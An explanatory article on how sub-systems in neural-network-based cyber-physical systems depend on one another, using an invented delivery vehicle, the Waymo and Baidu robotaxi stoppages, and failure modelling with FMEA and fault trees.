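# Dependence between sub-systems in neural-network-based cyber-physical systems, and resilience when a component misbehaves

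## Cyber-physical systems, learned components and the ways a part can misbehave

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include cars with automatic braking, aircraft, factory robots, power grids and insulin pumps. Each consists of sub-systems, which have their own functions and interfaces to one another. In a growing number of these systems, some sub-systems are learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Learned components work alongside conventional software, sensors, motors and people, and they sometimes behave unexpectedly. Engineers therefore want to know how the sub-systems depend on one another and whether the whole system still does its job when one of them misbehaves.

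The US National Science Foundation started the first big research programme on cyber-physical systems in 2006, according to *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Veith, Fischer and colleagues, 2019). The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, defines them more fully as systems that combine computation, communication, sensing and actuation with physical systems to carry out time-sensitive functions. The definition includes time because the physical world keeps changing during the latency, which is the delay between a sensor measuring something and the rest of the system being able to use the result.

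### The control loop

The parts of a cyber-physical system form a loop. A sensor measures some part of the world, and perception software turns the raw measurement into a description, such as "pedestrian, 40 m ahead". A planner decides how to respond, a controller converts the decision into commands, and an actuator (a brake, a motor, a valve) carries them out. The action changes the physical world, which the sensor then measures again. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. If an output is wrong, the system may correct it after the next measurement, or the wrong action may put the system in a harder situation.

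*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019), a review of research on neural networks in this setting, describes the loop as three flows: information from sensors to controller, decisions from controller to actuators, and action from actuators to the world. A camera is one component of a car, but it contains its own lens, image sensor and processor, and the car may in turn be one component of a traffic system, so what counts as a sub-system depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. People can be inside that boundary, as operators who share control, or outside it, like pedestrians the system must sense and respond to.

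Neural networks most often sit in the perception step, though some systems also use them for planning or control. A network consists of layers of simple computing nodes, and training adjusts the numerical weights on the connections between them. If the developers fix the weights before delivery, the network is deterministic, so the same image gives the same answer every time. Veith and colleagues still see a conflict between the statistical nature of neural networks and the expectation among engineers of cyber-physical systems that behaviour will be nearly deterministic, within strict margins of error. The answer to any one image is fixed, but engineers can only estimate, over many images, how often the answers are right. Some wrong answers are normal, and developers often do not even try to bring the error on the training examples down to zero, since a network that fits them perfectly tends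 to do worse on new ones.

### An example vehicle

Take a small delivery vehicle that drives itself through a town at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The vehicle and all its numbers are inventions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It has these parts:

- a camera network, which finds pedestrians and other road users in camera images;
- a radar detector, which finds objects and their distances in radar echoes;
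- fusion, which merges the two results into one list of obstacles;
- a planner, which chooses speed and path;
- a brake controller, which turns the planner's orders into brake pressure;
- one shared computer, which runs all of this software.

When an obstacle appears, 0.5 s pass before the brakes take hold. After that the vehicle slows by 5 m/s every second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

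*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m.

A pedestrian who steps out more than 30 m ahead is safe if every part works on time. That distance includes no safety margin, so if the delay grows from 0.5 to 0.7 s, the vehicle needs 33 m to stop and is still moving at about 5.5 m/s (roughly 20 km/h) when it reaches a pedestrian 30 m away.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard vocabulary for what goes wrong in computer systems. A failure is an event in which the service that a component delivers to others departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be its cause.

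An example from the delivery vehicle shows how the terms connect. Suppose that fusion stores the distance to the nearest obstacle in whole metres, as a binary number, and that the memory cell for the digit worth 32 has worn out and always reads 1. The worn cell is a fault, but it has no effect while the nearest obstacle is between 32 and 63 m away, because the digit should then be 1 anyway. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. Then a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead. The stored distance should be 30 m (16 + 8 + 4 + 2), but the worn cell adds 32 and makes it 62 m. The fault is now active, and the stored number is an error.

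Fusion fails when it sends the 62 to the planner. For the planner, the wrong number is an external fault. Suppose the planner orders full braking once the reported distance is 30 m or less. Its representation of the road is now wrong (an error), so it orders constant speed (a failure of the planner). The brake controller carries out the order exactly. As the vehicle closes in, the true distance falls to zero, but the reported distance never falls below 32 m, so the planner never orders braking. The vehicle hits the pedestrian without slowing down, which is the failure of the system as a whole.

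An error propagates when it passes from one component into another. Some errors are masked instead, which means they disappear without affecting the vehicle's behaviour. This can happen when fresh data overwrites a wrong value before any component reads it, or when a second measurement overrides it.

Standards use these terms differently. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, keeps the order above. As Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, an abnormal condition (fault) may appear as a discrepancy from the correct value (error), which may end an intended behaviour (failure). *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) instead follows the software vocabulary of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action, such as a programmer's slip, that leads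 to a fault in the software. The usage of Avižienis and colleagues suits questions about dependence better, because it links the failure of one component to the fault of the next.

### What the other components receive

A planner has access only to the messages the camera network sends, not to the network's internal workings. It is therefore useful to classify misbehaviour by what arrives or fails to arrive at the interface, whatever the cause.

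| Misbehaviour | Example in the delivery vehicle | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The camera network stops sending | A timer |
| Late output | A correct detection arrives 0.2 s late; the vehicle has gone 3 m further | A trustworthy time stamp |
| Stale output | The camera network resends a distance from 0.4 s ago; a standing pedestrian is 6 m closer than reported | A time stamp from the moment of measurement |
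| Wrong value | The reported distance is −4 m, or jumps by 200 m between two images | A check on range or rate of change |
| Plausible but wrong value, no alarm | The report gives 62 m for a pedestrian at 30 m, or an empty road | An independent source of information |

Avižienis and colleagues use similar main categories. They distinguish content failures from timing failures, in which output arrives early or late. They also include halt failures, in which the output freezes, with silence as a special case. When both content and timing are wrong but output continues, they call the failure erratic. Stale output is slightly hard to classify under this scheme. It arrives on schedule and its content was once correct, so a check on timing or content alone can accept it.

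They also ask whether a component signals its own failure. If a camera reports "lens blocked", the planner has time to slow the vehicle. Neural networks usually fail without any such signal, which leaves the planner nothing to react to. A network produces an output for any image of the right size, even one unlike anything in its training data, and a wrong output has the same format as a right one. A component can also report an object that isn't there. Possenti and colleagues list radar reflections that produce ghost targets, and a vehicle that brakes hard for one can cause a rear-end collision.

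Components that should receive the same output may receive different versions of it. Avižienis and colleagues call such failures inconsistent, or Byzantine. In the delivery vehicle, fusion might receive an intact list of detections while the planner, through another connection, receives a damaged copy that looks fine by itself.

### Broken parts, bugs and functional insufficiency

The same wrong distance can have quite different origins, and the safety standards attach different procedures to them.

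Random hardware faults, such as the worn memory cell, come from physical wear, production defects or disturbances such as radiation. Possenti and colleagues describe others in the sensors of automated vehicles, such as dead pixels in a camera or a fading laser diode that shortens the range of a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but manufacturers can work out a failure rate per hour by observing many identical parts.

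Software bugs are systematic faults, or design defects. A bug is present in every copy of a program from the start and produces an error whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. According to Avižienis and colleagues, many of the bugs that remain in large programs are hard to reproduce because these conditions can be rare combinations of inputs and internal state.

Functional insufficiency means that a component does what it was built or trained to do, but that this is not good enough for the situation. The term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the companion standard to ISO 26262. It covers both inadequate specifications and inadequate performance of electrical or electronic elements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) stresses that hazards from functional insufficiency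 can arise without any electrical or electronic failure, even in components that an ISO 26262 analysis has rated as non-critical.

Suppose a man in a long rain cape crosses the road with a ladder on his shoulder, and the neural network that processes the camera images detects no pedestrian. The lens is clean, the computer works properly and the weights are those that training produced. Replacing the computer would not prevent the miss, and a programmer would find no faulty line of code to correct. The developers can add pictures of people with ladders to the training data and retrain the network, but this may also change its outputs for other images.

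Safety analysts can still include a missed detection in a fault tree, which traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a fault tree for an emergency braking system with a learned sign detector, assuming that the camera works normally. The tree has separate entries for random hardware failure and the detector's malfunction. The malfunction entry explicitly stands for insufficient performance and covers both false alarms and missed signs.

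The probability in that entry is difficult to specify because it depends on operating conditions. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day in dry weather and 1 in 20 on rainy nights. If 5% of its encounters fall on rainy nights and the rest on dry days, the average miss rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345, about 1 in 290. In a fleet that makes half its deliveries on rainy nights, the same detector's average miss rate is 0.0255, about 1 in 39, which is more than seven times higher. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions, since heat and vibration speed up wear, but a network's miss rate can change from one street to the next. A network's misses also cluster, because the image a tenth of a second later shows almost the same man with the same ladder, and the network will probably miss him again.

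Researchers disagree about whether all this justifies a separate category. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that ISO 21448 gives functional insufficiencies their own framework and terms because they need different countermeasures from faults. The paper objects that engineers then have to keep two sets of analyses consistent, and that ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance target for one component. Possenti and colleagues instead use "fault" broadly, for both broken sensors and fog, because both corrupt the output and they often act together. One can also stretch the older vocabulary to cover functional insufficiencies. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what a system is meant to do, regardless of its written specification, so a missed pedestrian counts as a failure and the gap in the training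 data could count as a development fault.

That reading is consistent, but it gives little help in choosing a remedy. The origin of a wrong message makes no difference to the planner in the half second it has to react, but it matters to the people who must prevent the next one, because spare parts and bug fixes would not prevent the error in the example of the man with the ladder. ISO has since kept the division and extended it to machine learning. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts parts of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system. For functional insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448 and includes a causal model of where they come from.

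### Zhang and Li's review

In 2019, Zhang and Li examined research on neural networks and argued that engineers had to rethink how they analyze failure modes and their effects, dependence between sub-systems, and resilience. Resilience is the ability to keep acceptable service under disruption or regain it in time. They wrote that even when some hardware or software does not behave as expected, the system should sense the risk, avoid it before an incident, and limit the harm if an incident happens.

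The reviewers searched six digital libraries and found 950 papers after removing duplicates. Successive rounds of reading left 27, and their reference lists added 56, for a total of 83 studies published between 2011 and 2018. The largest group, 31 studies, was about making networks easier to interpret. Another 17 dealt with robustness, mostly against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. Eleven dealt with tolerance of hardware and software failures.

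Zhang and Li then compared the studies with the properties that IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, sets out for safety-related software. Under software architecture design, they found five studies on fault tolerance and none on defence against common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two or more components fail together. Four of the five dealt with networks and their computations, for example by enlarging a network so that it could absorb faulty calculations, or by combining networks trained on different data. Only the fifth dealt with the behaviour of the machine, using a controller's learned features to predict when the controller was about to fail so that a robot could discard the action.

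The zero applies only to this sample. The search terms included "deep learning", "safety" and "verification", but not "common cause" or "redundancy", and a study of redundant brakes without a neural network would not have qualified. Zhang and Li also classified each study only by its main contribution, and counted 59 of the 83 as general work not tied to a particular kind of machine. At least one study did address dependence between sub-systems. It injected faults into openpilot, an open-source program for automated driving, and followed them through the software to see which ones made the vehicle unsafe.

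## The kinds of dependence between sub-systems

Sub-system B depends on sub-system A if B's behaviour, or its chance of failing, changes with A's. In terms of probability, their failures are dependent when

P(B fails | A fails) ≠ P(B fails),

where the left side is the chance that B fails in those cases where A has failed. Both figures must refer to the same operating conditions. In the delivery vehicle, suppose that the planner sends its orders late in 1 control cycle out of 1,000 overall, but in 1 out of 10 when the camera network has overrun its time. The planner is then 100 times as likely to be late when the camera network is slow.

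The inequality can hold because one sub-system influences the other or because both share a cause. To test whether A influences B, engineers can force A to misbehave, leave everything else alone and watch whether B changes. If A and B often fail together but forcing either one to misbehave has no effect on the other, they probably share a cause. The remedy depends on the cause, since a check on A's output helps when A influences B but does nothing about a failing battery that supplies both.

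*Cyber-Physical Systems, a new formal paradigm to model redundancy and resiliency* (Lezoche and Panetto, 2018) describes a function by its inputs and outputs, and draws a "dependency relation" wherever one function's output feeds another's input. As a definition of dependence, this is too wide, because a function may not use everything it receives. The camera network might report the colour of each pedestrian's coat to a planner that ignores colour. The definition is also too narrow, because it misses dependence that involves no exchange of data. The radar detector and the brake controller exchange no messages, but both stop when the shared computer loses power. Lezoche and Panetto's model does allow two systems to have a component in common, such as one computing node that supervises two production activities, but the arrows between functions do not show it.

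### Data flow and shared resources

The most visible kind of dependence arises when one sub-system needs another's output. The planner needs the obstacle list from fusion, which needs detections from the camera network and the radar detector. The strength of this dependence varies with conditions, even though the connections stay the same. In clear weather, if the camera network misses a pedestrian, a radar echo may make up for it. In thick fog, the camera contributes almost nothing, so fusion depends almost entirely on the radar.

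Dependence can also run against the direction of the data. Suppose the radar detector writes its results to a recorder that has no part in driving, and waits for each write to finish before it processes the next echo. The recorder sends no measurements back, but when its disk fills up, the radar detector waits forever and fusion stops receiving radar data.

Sub-systems that use the same resource can disturb each other without exchanging any data. In the delivery vehicle, all programs run in turn on one computer and must finish within a control cycle of 100 ms. Normally the camera network takes 50 ms and the other programs take 40 ms. In a crowded street the camera network has more candidate detections to sort and takes 70 ms, which raises the total to 110 ms. The brake command then misses its deadline and is delayed until the next cycle. The vehicle travels another 1.5 m in that time, although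 every detection was correct and the brake controller has no defect. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on resilience in cyber-physical systems, describes how the same problem can affect a controller's stability. The controller may be provably stable at the assumed sampling rate, but a task that overruns can increase the delay beyond what the proof allows without being noticed.

Sub-systems can also depend on each other through a shared power supply. If the brake pump and the computer run on the same battery, a surge in the current drawn by the pump can lower the voltage enough to restart the computer.

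Clocks and calibration are less obvious resources that sub-systems depend on. Fusion matches a camera detection with a radar detection by time and position. If the sensors' separate clocks drift 0.1 s apart while the vehicle approaches a pedestrian at 15 m/s, the pedestrian appears in two places 1.5 m apart, and fusion may report two obstacles or reject one detection as noise. A common clock prevents this disagreement, but if it jumps, both time stamps are wrong by the same amount and still match. Calibration includes the angle between the camera and the radar. If a bump turns the radar by 2°, the measured position of an object 30 m away shifts sideways by about 1 m. Bulusu notes that such drift can make fusion misinterpret its data even when each sensor works correctly.

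### Coupling through the physical world

No cable runs from the brakes to the camera, but hard braking tips the vehicle forward and the camera with it. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road, and the software calculates the distance to a pedestrian from the angle *θ* between the horizontal and the line to the pedestrian's feet:

*d* = 1.5/tan *θ*.

The planner orders full braking when the reported distance reaches 30 m. When the brakes take hold half a second later, the pedestrian is 22.5 m away and *θ* is 3.81°. Braking pitches the camera down by 1°, so the pedestrian's feet appear 2.81° below the camera's axis, and software that assumes a level camera reports a distance of about 30.5 m. If fusion relies on the camera for distance, this exceeds the planner's 30 m threshold, and the planner cancels the braking. The nose rises, the reported distance returns to its true value, and the planner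 orders braking again. The vehicle needed the full 30 m to stop, but it has covered part of that distance without braking.

Engineers will not find this problem by testing the camera network on recorded images, because the planner's braking cannot change the camera's tilt in images already recorded. The problem appears only in closed-loop operation or in a calculation that includes the suspension.

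Bulusu gives two examples from drones. In one, an attacker plays a tone at the right pitch to make the mechanism inside a gyroscope resonate. The gyroscope then reports false rotation, and the drone's controller corrects for a movement that never happened. In the other, which involves no attacker, a heavier load changes how readily a drone turns, so control settings chosen for a lighter load can make it unstable. Similarly, if a full load of parcels cuts the delivery vehicle's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 7.5 + 225/8 = 35.6 m to stop, while the planner still uses 30 m.

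### Shared origin

Two sub-systems can also depend on each other because of how people developed them. Suppose developers label radar training data by looking at camera images taken at the same moment. If they overlook a man in dark clothes, they label his radar echo as background. The camera network and the radar detector may then both learn to ignore such people, even though they use different physics and run separate programs. A shared specification can have the same effect. If it defines a pedestrian as a person standing or walking, two teams can follow it and build detectors that both miss a person in a wheelchair. Measurements are needed to determine how often such errors coincide and how that affects the usefulness of a second sensor.

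Vehicles in a fleet usually share an origin, since they run the same software with the same weights. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three driverless cars from the US robotaxi company Waymo drove into the same construction zone in California on 5 November 2026. The cars met the same scene, so their shared software may not be the only reason, but the state's motor vehicle department described such incursions as recurring. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles by the end of the month. The recalls followed cases in which cars entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and they covered the whole fleet, whereas a worn part would have led to the recall of only the cars that contained it.

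Simulators are a newer source of dependence between sub-systems. Baidu trains its Apollo Go robotaxis with a simulator called Apollo World. The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports that it generates up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day, with both camera and LiDAR data. If such a simulator rendered wet roads incorrectly in both kinds of data, two otherwise separate detectors could learn matching mistakes.

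### Dependence that training creates

When developers train one component on the outputs of another, the first adapts to the second's errors. Suppose the camera network reports every distance 10% too short, so a pedestrian at 30 m appears at 27 m. Developers then train a planner on these reports and on records of safe human driving. The planner learns to brake at a reported 27 m, which is really 30 m, and the vehicle stops in time.

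Later another team corrects the camera network, which now reports a true 30 m as 30 m and scores better on every test of distance. The unchanged planner still waits until the reported distance is 27 m before braking, but that is now the true distance. After the half-second delay only 19.5 m remain for braking, so the improvement to the camera network causes the vehicle to hit the pedestrian at about 5.5 m/s.

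This differs from ordinary data flow because the planner depends on the errors that the camera network made during training, as well as on its current messages. Conventional software can have the same dependence, since an engineer who tunes a braking threshold by hand on the same reports will also end up with 27 m. But the engineer can write down the reason for the correction, while training spreads it over many weights without recording the reason.

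*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) is an early account of the problem, which it sums up as "changing anything changes everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input in the presence of all the others, so if one input changes, the best weights for the rest may change too. In one of the paper's examples, an input signal is miscalibrated. A model trained on that signal has probably adjusted to the error, so correcting the signal without warning can make the model's predictions worse. The paper also describes chains in which each model learns to correct the one before it. Such a chain can reach a deadlock, where improving any single model makes the whole system worse. The paper draws on experience with large software systems and does not measure how often these problems occur.

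Retraining the planner would fix the delivery vehicle, because the planner can easily learn to correct for a constant error of 10%. However, *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that a better upstream model can make downstream models worse even after developers retrain them. The effect also appeared in an experiment with a driving system that estimates distance from a pair of cameras and passes the result to detectors for cars and pedestrians.

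This can happen when a network's average error falls but its error on a rare class of object rises. Suppose the old camera network misjudges all distances by 2 m on average. The new one is off by 0.6 m for cars, which make up 95% of the test objects, and by 8 m for pedestrians, the other 5%. Its average error is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.97 m, less than half the old figure. If the errors for pedestrians are random scatter, the planner cannot learn to correct them, because the message no longer contains the information it needs. Wu and colleagues show that such cases exist in a realistic system, but their experiments do not measure how often ordinary updates cause them.

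### People, remote services and infrastructure

The delivery vehicle also depends on things its manufacturer did not build. It needs the mobile network, maps, traffic signals and, when its software has low confidence, a remote assistant. The assistants are a shared resource, like the computer, but vehicles may have to queue for them.

Vehicles that exchange no messages can still depend on each other if they share assistants, because each vehicle's chance of getting stuck depends on how many others are on the road. Suppose a fleet has 200 vehicles and 4 assistants, who each need 30 s per request. Together the assistants can answer 480 requests an hour. On a normal day each vehicle sends one request an hour, so the assistants are idle more than half the time. If a power cut turns off the traffic signals, each vehicle needs help after every 12 minutes of driving. That would make 1,000 requests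 an hour if no vehicle had to wait, but the assistants can still answer only 480, or one per vehicle every 25 minutes. Each vehicle therefore drives for 12 minutes and then stands at a junction for about 13, so roughly 104 of the 200 are standing still at any moment. A fleet of 80 vehicles would send at most 400 requests an hour under the same conditions, and the assistants could keep up.

*Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) distinguishes four types of dependence at this larger scale, among systems such as power grids, railways and telecommunications.

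| Type | Between infrastructures | In the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: one needs the material output of the other | A railway brings coal to a power station, which supplies the railway's signals | The computer needs current from the battery |
| Cyber: one needs information that the other carries | Grid operators need telecommunications to control substations | The planner needs the list from fusion |
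| Geographic: one local event affects both | A flood damages a cable and a pipeline in the same trench | Mud covers a camera and a radar mounted side by side |
| Logical: any other mechanism, often human decisions | Cheap fuel leads to more driving and congested roads | Two teams work from the same incomplete specification |

The geographic type is useful when engineers list dependences from software diagrams, because it adds where the parts are located. Two sensors with separate power, computers and training data can still fail together if they sit behind the same dirty panel. The logical type is less helpful here because it covers whatever the other three leave out, so shared training data, a tuning habit and a government rule would all go into one category.

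Rinaldi and colleagues also separate dependence, which runs one way, from interdependence, which runs both ways. The power station and the railway need each other, so trouble in one can spread to the other and back. They ask analysts to record whether an infrastructure is in normal operation, under stress or under repair, because links that hardly matter on an ordinary day, such as the idle assistants in the example, may become decisive in an emergency.

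### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes requested human confirmation that crossing was safe. The outage caused a spike in these requests, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

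Waymo's cars coped fairly well at the start of San Francisco's December blackout. As it continued into the evening, the cars' requests for help overloaded the remote staff, a Waymo director testified at a city hearing in March 2026 (The Voice of San Francisco). About 70 people were on duty at any time for the whole fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles in December (Cyprus Mail), or about one person for every 36 cars. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes.

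Several kinds of dependence acted together:

- The cars depended on outside infrastructure, the traffic signals.
- They had a common origin, so the same cautious rule sent requests from all over the city within hours.
- The requests met in a shared resource, the remote staff.
- Stalled cars then obstructed the road for everyone else, a coupling through the physical world. Wang mentions fire trucks and buses stuck behind them.

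The city and Waymo also depended on each other, since the city needed Waymo to move its cars and Waymo relied on first responders to clear some of them. The surge of requests that had stalled the cars also delayed answers on the hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Emergency dispatchers called that line 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

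Accounts of the communications differ. CBS News reported that mobile service failed and cars lost contact with their base, and that there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Waymo blamed the backlog, which implies that many requests did get through. Both could be true in different neighbourhoods, but Waymo's post does not divide the stops by cause. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith had raised both possibilities. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* adds that poor handling of requests beyond capacity can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. It also describes robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam requires moving the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

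The event fits the classification but exposes a weakness in it, because remote staff belong equally under "people and remote services" and "shared resources". The first category describes where the other party is, in this case outside the vehicle, and the second describes how a problem spreads. An analyst needs the location to know who can make a change and the mechanism to know which change would work.

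Waymo's main technical remedy was an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the load on the staff, but it also makes the cars depend on the outage information being correct and up to date.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. The stoppages began at about nine in the evening. Police reported no injuries and gave the preliminary cause as a "system malfunction".

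China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and resumed after an industry-wide safety review. As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Baidu had still disclosed nothing by 5 September, when its cars were back in parts of Wuhan, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

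TechNode (2026) reported analysts' suggestions that either a fault in communication with the cloud or a weakness in the algorithms had set off a "safe stop". *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, but names no source for this.

Under the classification, a lost cloud connection would be dependence on a remote service, and a software defect would be shared origin. Either could stop many cars within minutes, and the published evidence does not distinguish them well. One passenger told Chinese media that customer service had called it a network fault. But the same passenger had reached customer service from the car within about fifteen seconds, so the car still had some working phone link, even if its connection to the servers had failed. Baidu ran hundreds of robotaxis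 in Wuhan, and the reports do not explain why some stopped and others apparently did not. A list of the stopped cars with their software versions and server connections would help identify the cause.

The remedy depends on whether the fault lies in the connection or in the on-board software. Phoenix describes a draft national standard that would require a car to handle the situation with its own on-board system when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This would address a lost connection but do little about a defect in the on-board software, because every car would fall back on the same faulty program.

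### One network from sensor to action

The classification assumes that engineers can tell the parts apart, but some designs have few internal boundaries. Tesla, for example, uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times. In such a design, one network turns sensor data into driving commands, and training adjusts its layers together.

If one network replaced the delivery vehicle's camera network, radar detector, fusion and planner, most of the dependence described above would remain. The vehicle would still have its sensors, computer, battery, brake controller and remote assistants. The network could still run late and delay the brake controller, braking would still tilt the camera, and all vehicles in the fleet would still have the same network weights.

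Inside a neural network, it is harder to tell whether one layer has failed and passed an error to the next. Each layer has inputs and outputs, so it counts as a sub-system under Lezoche and Panetto's definition. But a layer's output might be 2,000 numbers with no written specification, and the first output with an agreed meaning may be the brake command. An engineer can recognise 62 m as the wrong distance for a pedestrian at 30 m, but has no correct value to compare with the 843rd number in a layer's output.

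Training can create dependence between parts of a neural network that no team designed as separate sub-systems. This dependence is still measurable, because the definition requires only that one part's behaviour changes with another's. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tested for it in an eight-layer image classifier in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They kept the first few layers of a trained network fixed, gave the remaining layers new random weights and retrained those on the same images. When the split was near the middle, the new network performed worse than the original, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training and retraining the upper layers alone could not restore that fit. Performance recovered when the researchers let all the layers train again.

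Some designs are intermediate. In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), Hu, Yang and colleagues describe a network with recognisable parts for tracking road users, mapping, predicting movements and planning, all trained to improve the final plan. People can read some of the intermediate results, such as the list of tracked objects, but the parts also pass each other internal features that have no plain meaning. A correct list therefore does not guarantee that the planning part used it.

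For failure analysis, it makes sense to treat a network as one sub-system unless its designers have specified an intermediate output and shown that later parts rely on it. If that output is a readable list of detected objects, for example, they can delete a pedestrian from the list and see whether the braking changes. If the vehicle brakes exactly as before, a monitor that checks the list is not checking the information that controls the brakes.

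## Modelling how one component's failure reaches the whole system

A list of dependences shows where an error can spread. To decide what to improve first in the delivery vehicle, engineers also need to know how often a failure in each part ends in a collision, and they use models to work this out. The oldest models are tables and diagrams that an analyst fills in by hand. Later ones derive the paths of failure from the system's design documents, or include causes outside the vehicle, such as fog, that affect several parts at once.

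### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the parts. The analysts take each component in turn and list the ways it can fail, which they call failure modes. For each mode they write down the cause, the effect on the vehicle and whatever would reveal the failure. Many teams then give scores from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency of occurrence and for difficulty of detection, and multiply the three. The product is the risk priority number. Part of the table for the delivery vehicle, with invented scores, might look like this:

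| Component and failure mode | Effect on the vehicle | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network misses a pedestrian | No braking unless the radar detector finds them | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 |
| Radar detector reports a ghost target | Hard braking on an empty road | 6 | 5 | 7 | 210 |
| Shared computer stops | No braking orders at all | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Brakes lose pressure | The vehicle cannot stop | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
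| Camera network stops sending | A timer runs out and the planner slows the vehicle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

Going through every part makes a team consider failures that nobody had in mind. The ranking is less trustworthy, because the scores only put things in order, so their product has no clear meaning. A failure that scores 10, 1 and 5 gets the same 50 as one that scores 2, 5 and 5, though the first could kill someone and the second is a nuisance. The scores also depend on who gives them. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to use machine learning to make them more consistent. According to the review, language models suggest failure modes and make these tables faster to write, but their scores are inconsistent and people still have to check them.

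Because FMEA covers one failure at a time, its table has no row for the case in which the camera network and the radar detector miss the same pedestrian. It can also omit harm that arises between components. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated repair procedure. Its language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. The paper therefore extends FMEA to failure modes at interfaces.

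Pan and colleagues also argue that a reliability figure is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Changing the model may invalidate that evidence, so each time the developers retrain the delivery vehicle's camera network, they need new tests to support its occurrence score.

### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works downward. Bell Laboratories introduced it in 1962 and Boeing developed it into a practical tool for aerospace, according to *JFTA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models can trace malfunctions with fault trees. The international standard IEC 61025 now defines the method.

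The analysts put the unwanted event at the top, write down what could directly cause it, and repeat the step for each cause until they reach basic events that they do not break down further. Gates connect the levels. As Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, define them, the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while an OR gate needs just one. A tree for the delivery vehicle has two such gates. The probabilities are per encounter with a pedestrian:

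- The vehicle does not brake for the pedestrian (OR)
  - Both detectors miss the pedestrian (AND)
    - The camera network misses: 0.001
    - The radar detector misses: 0.001
  - The computer fails: 0.000001
  - The brakes fail: 0.0000001

If the basic events are independent, their probabilities multiply at the AND gate, so a double miss has probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. At the OR gate, the analyst multiplies the chances that each branch works and subtracts the result from 1:

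P = 1 − (1 − 0.000001) × (1 − 0.000001) × (1 − 0.0000001) ≈ 0.0000021.

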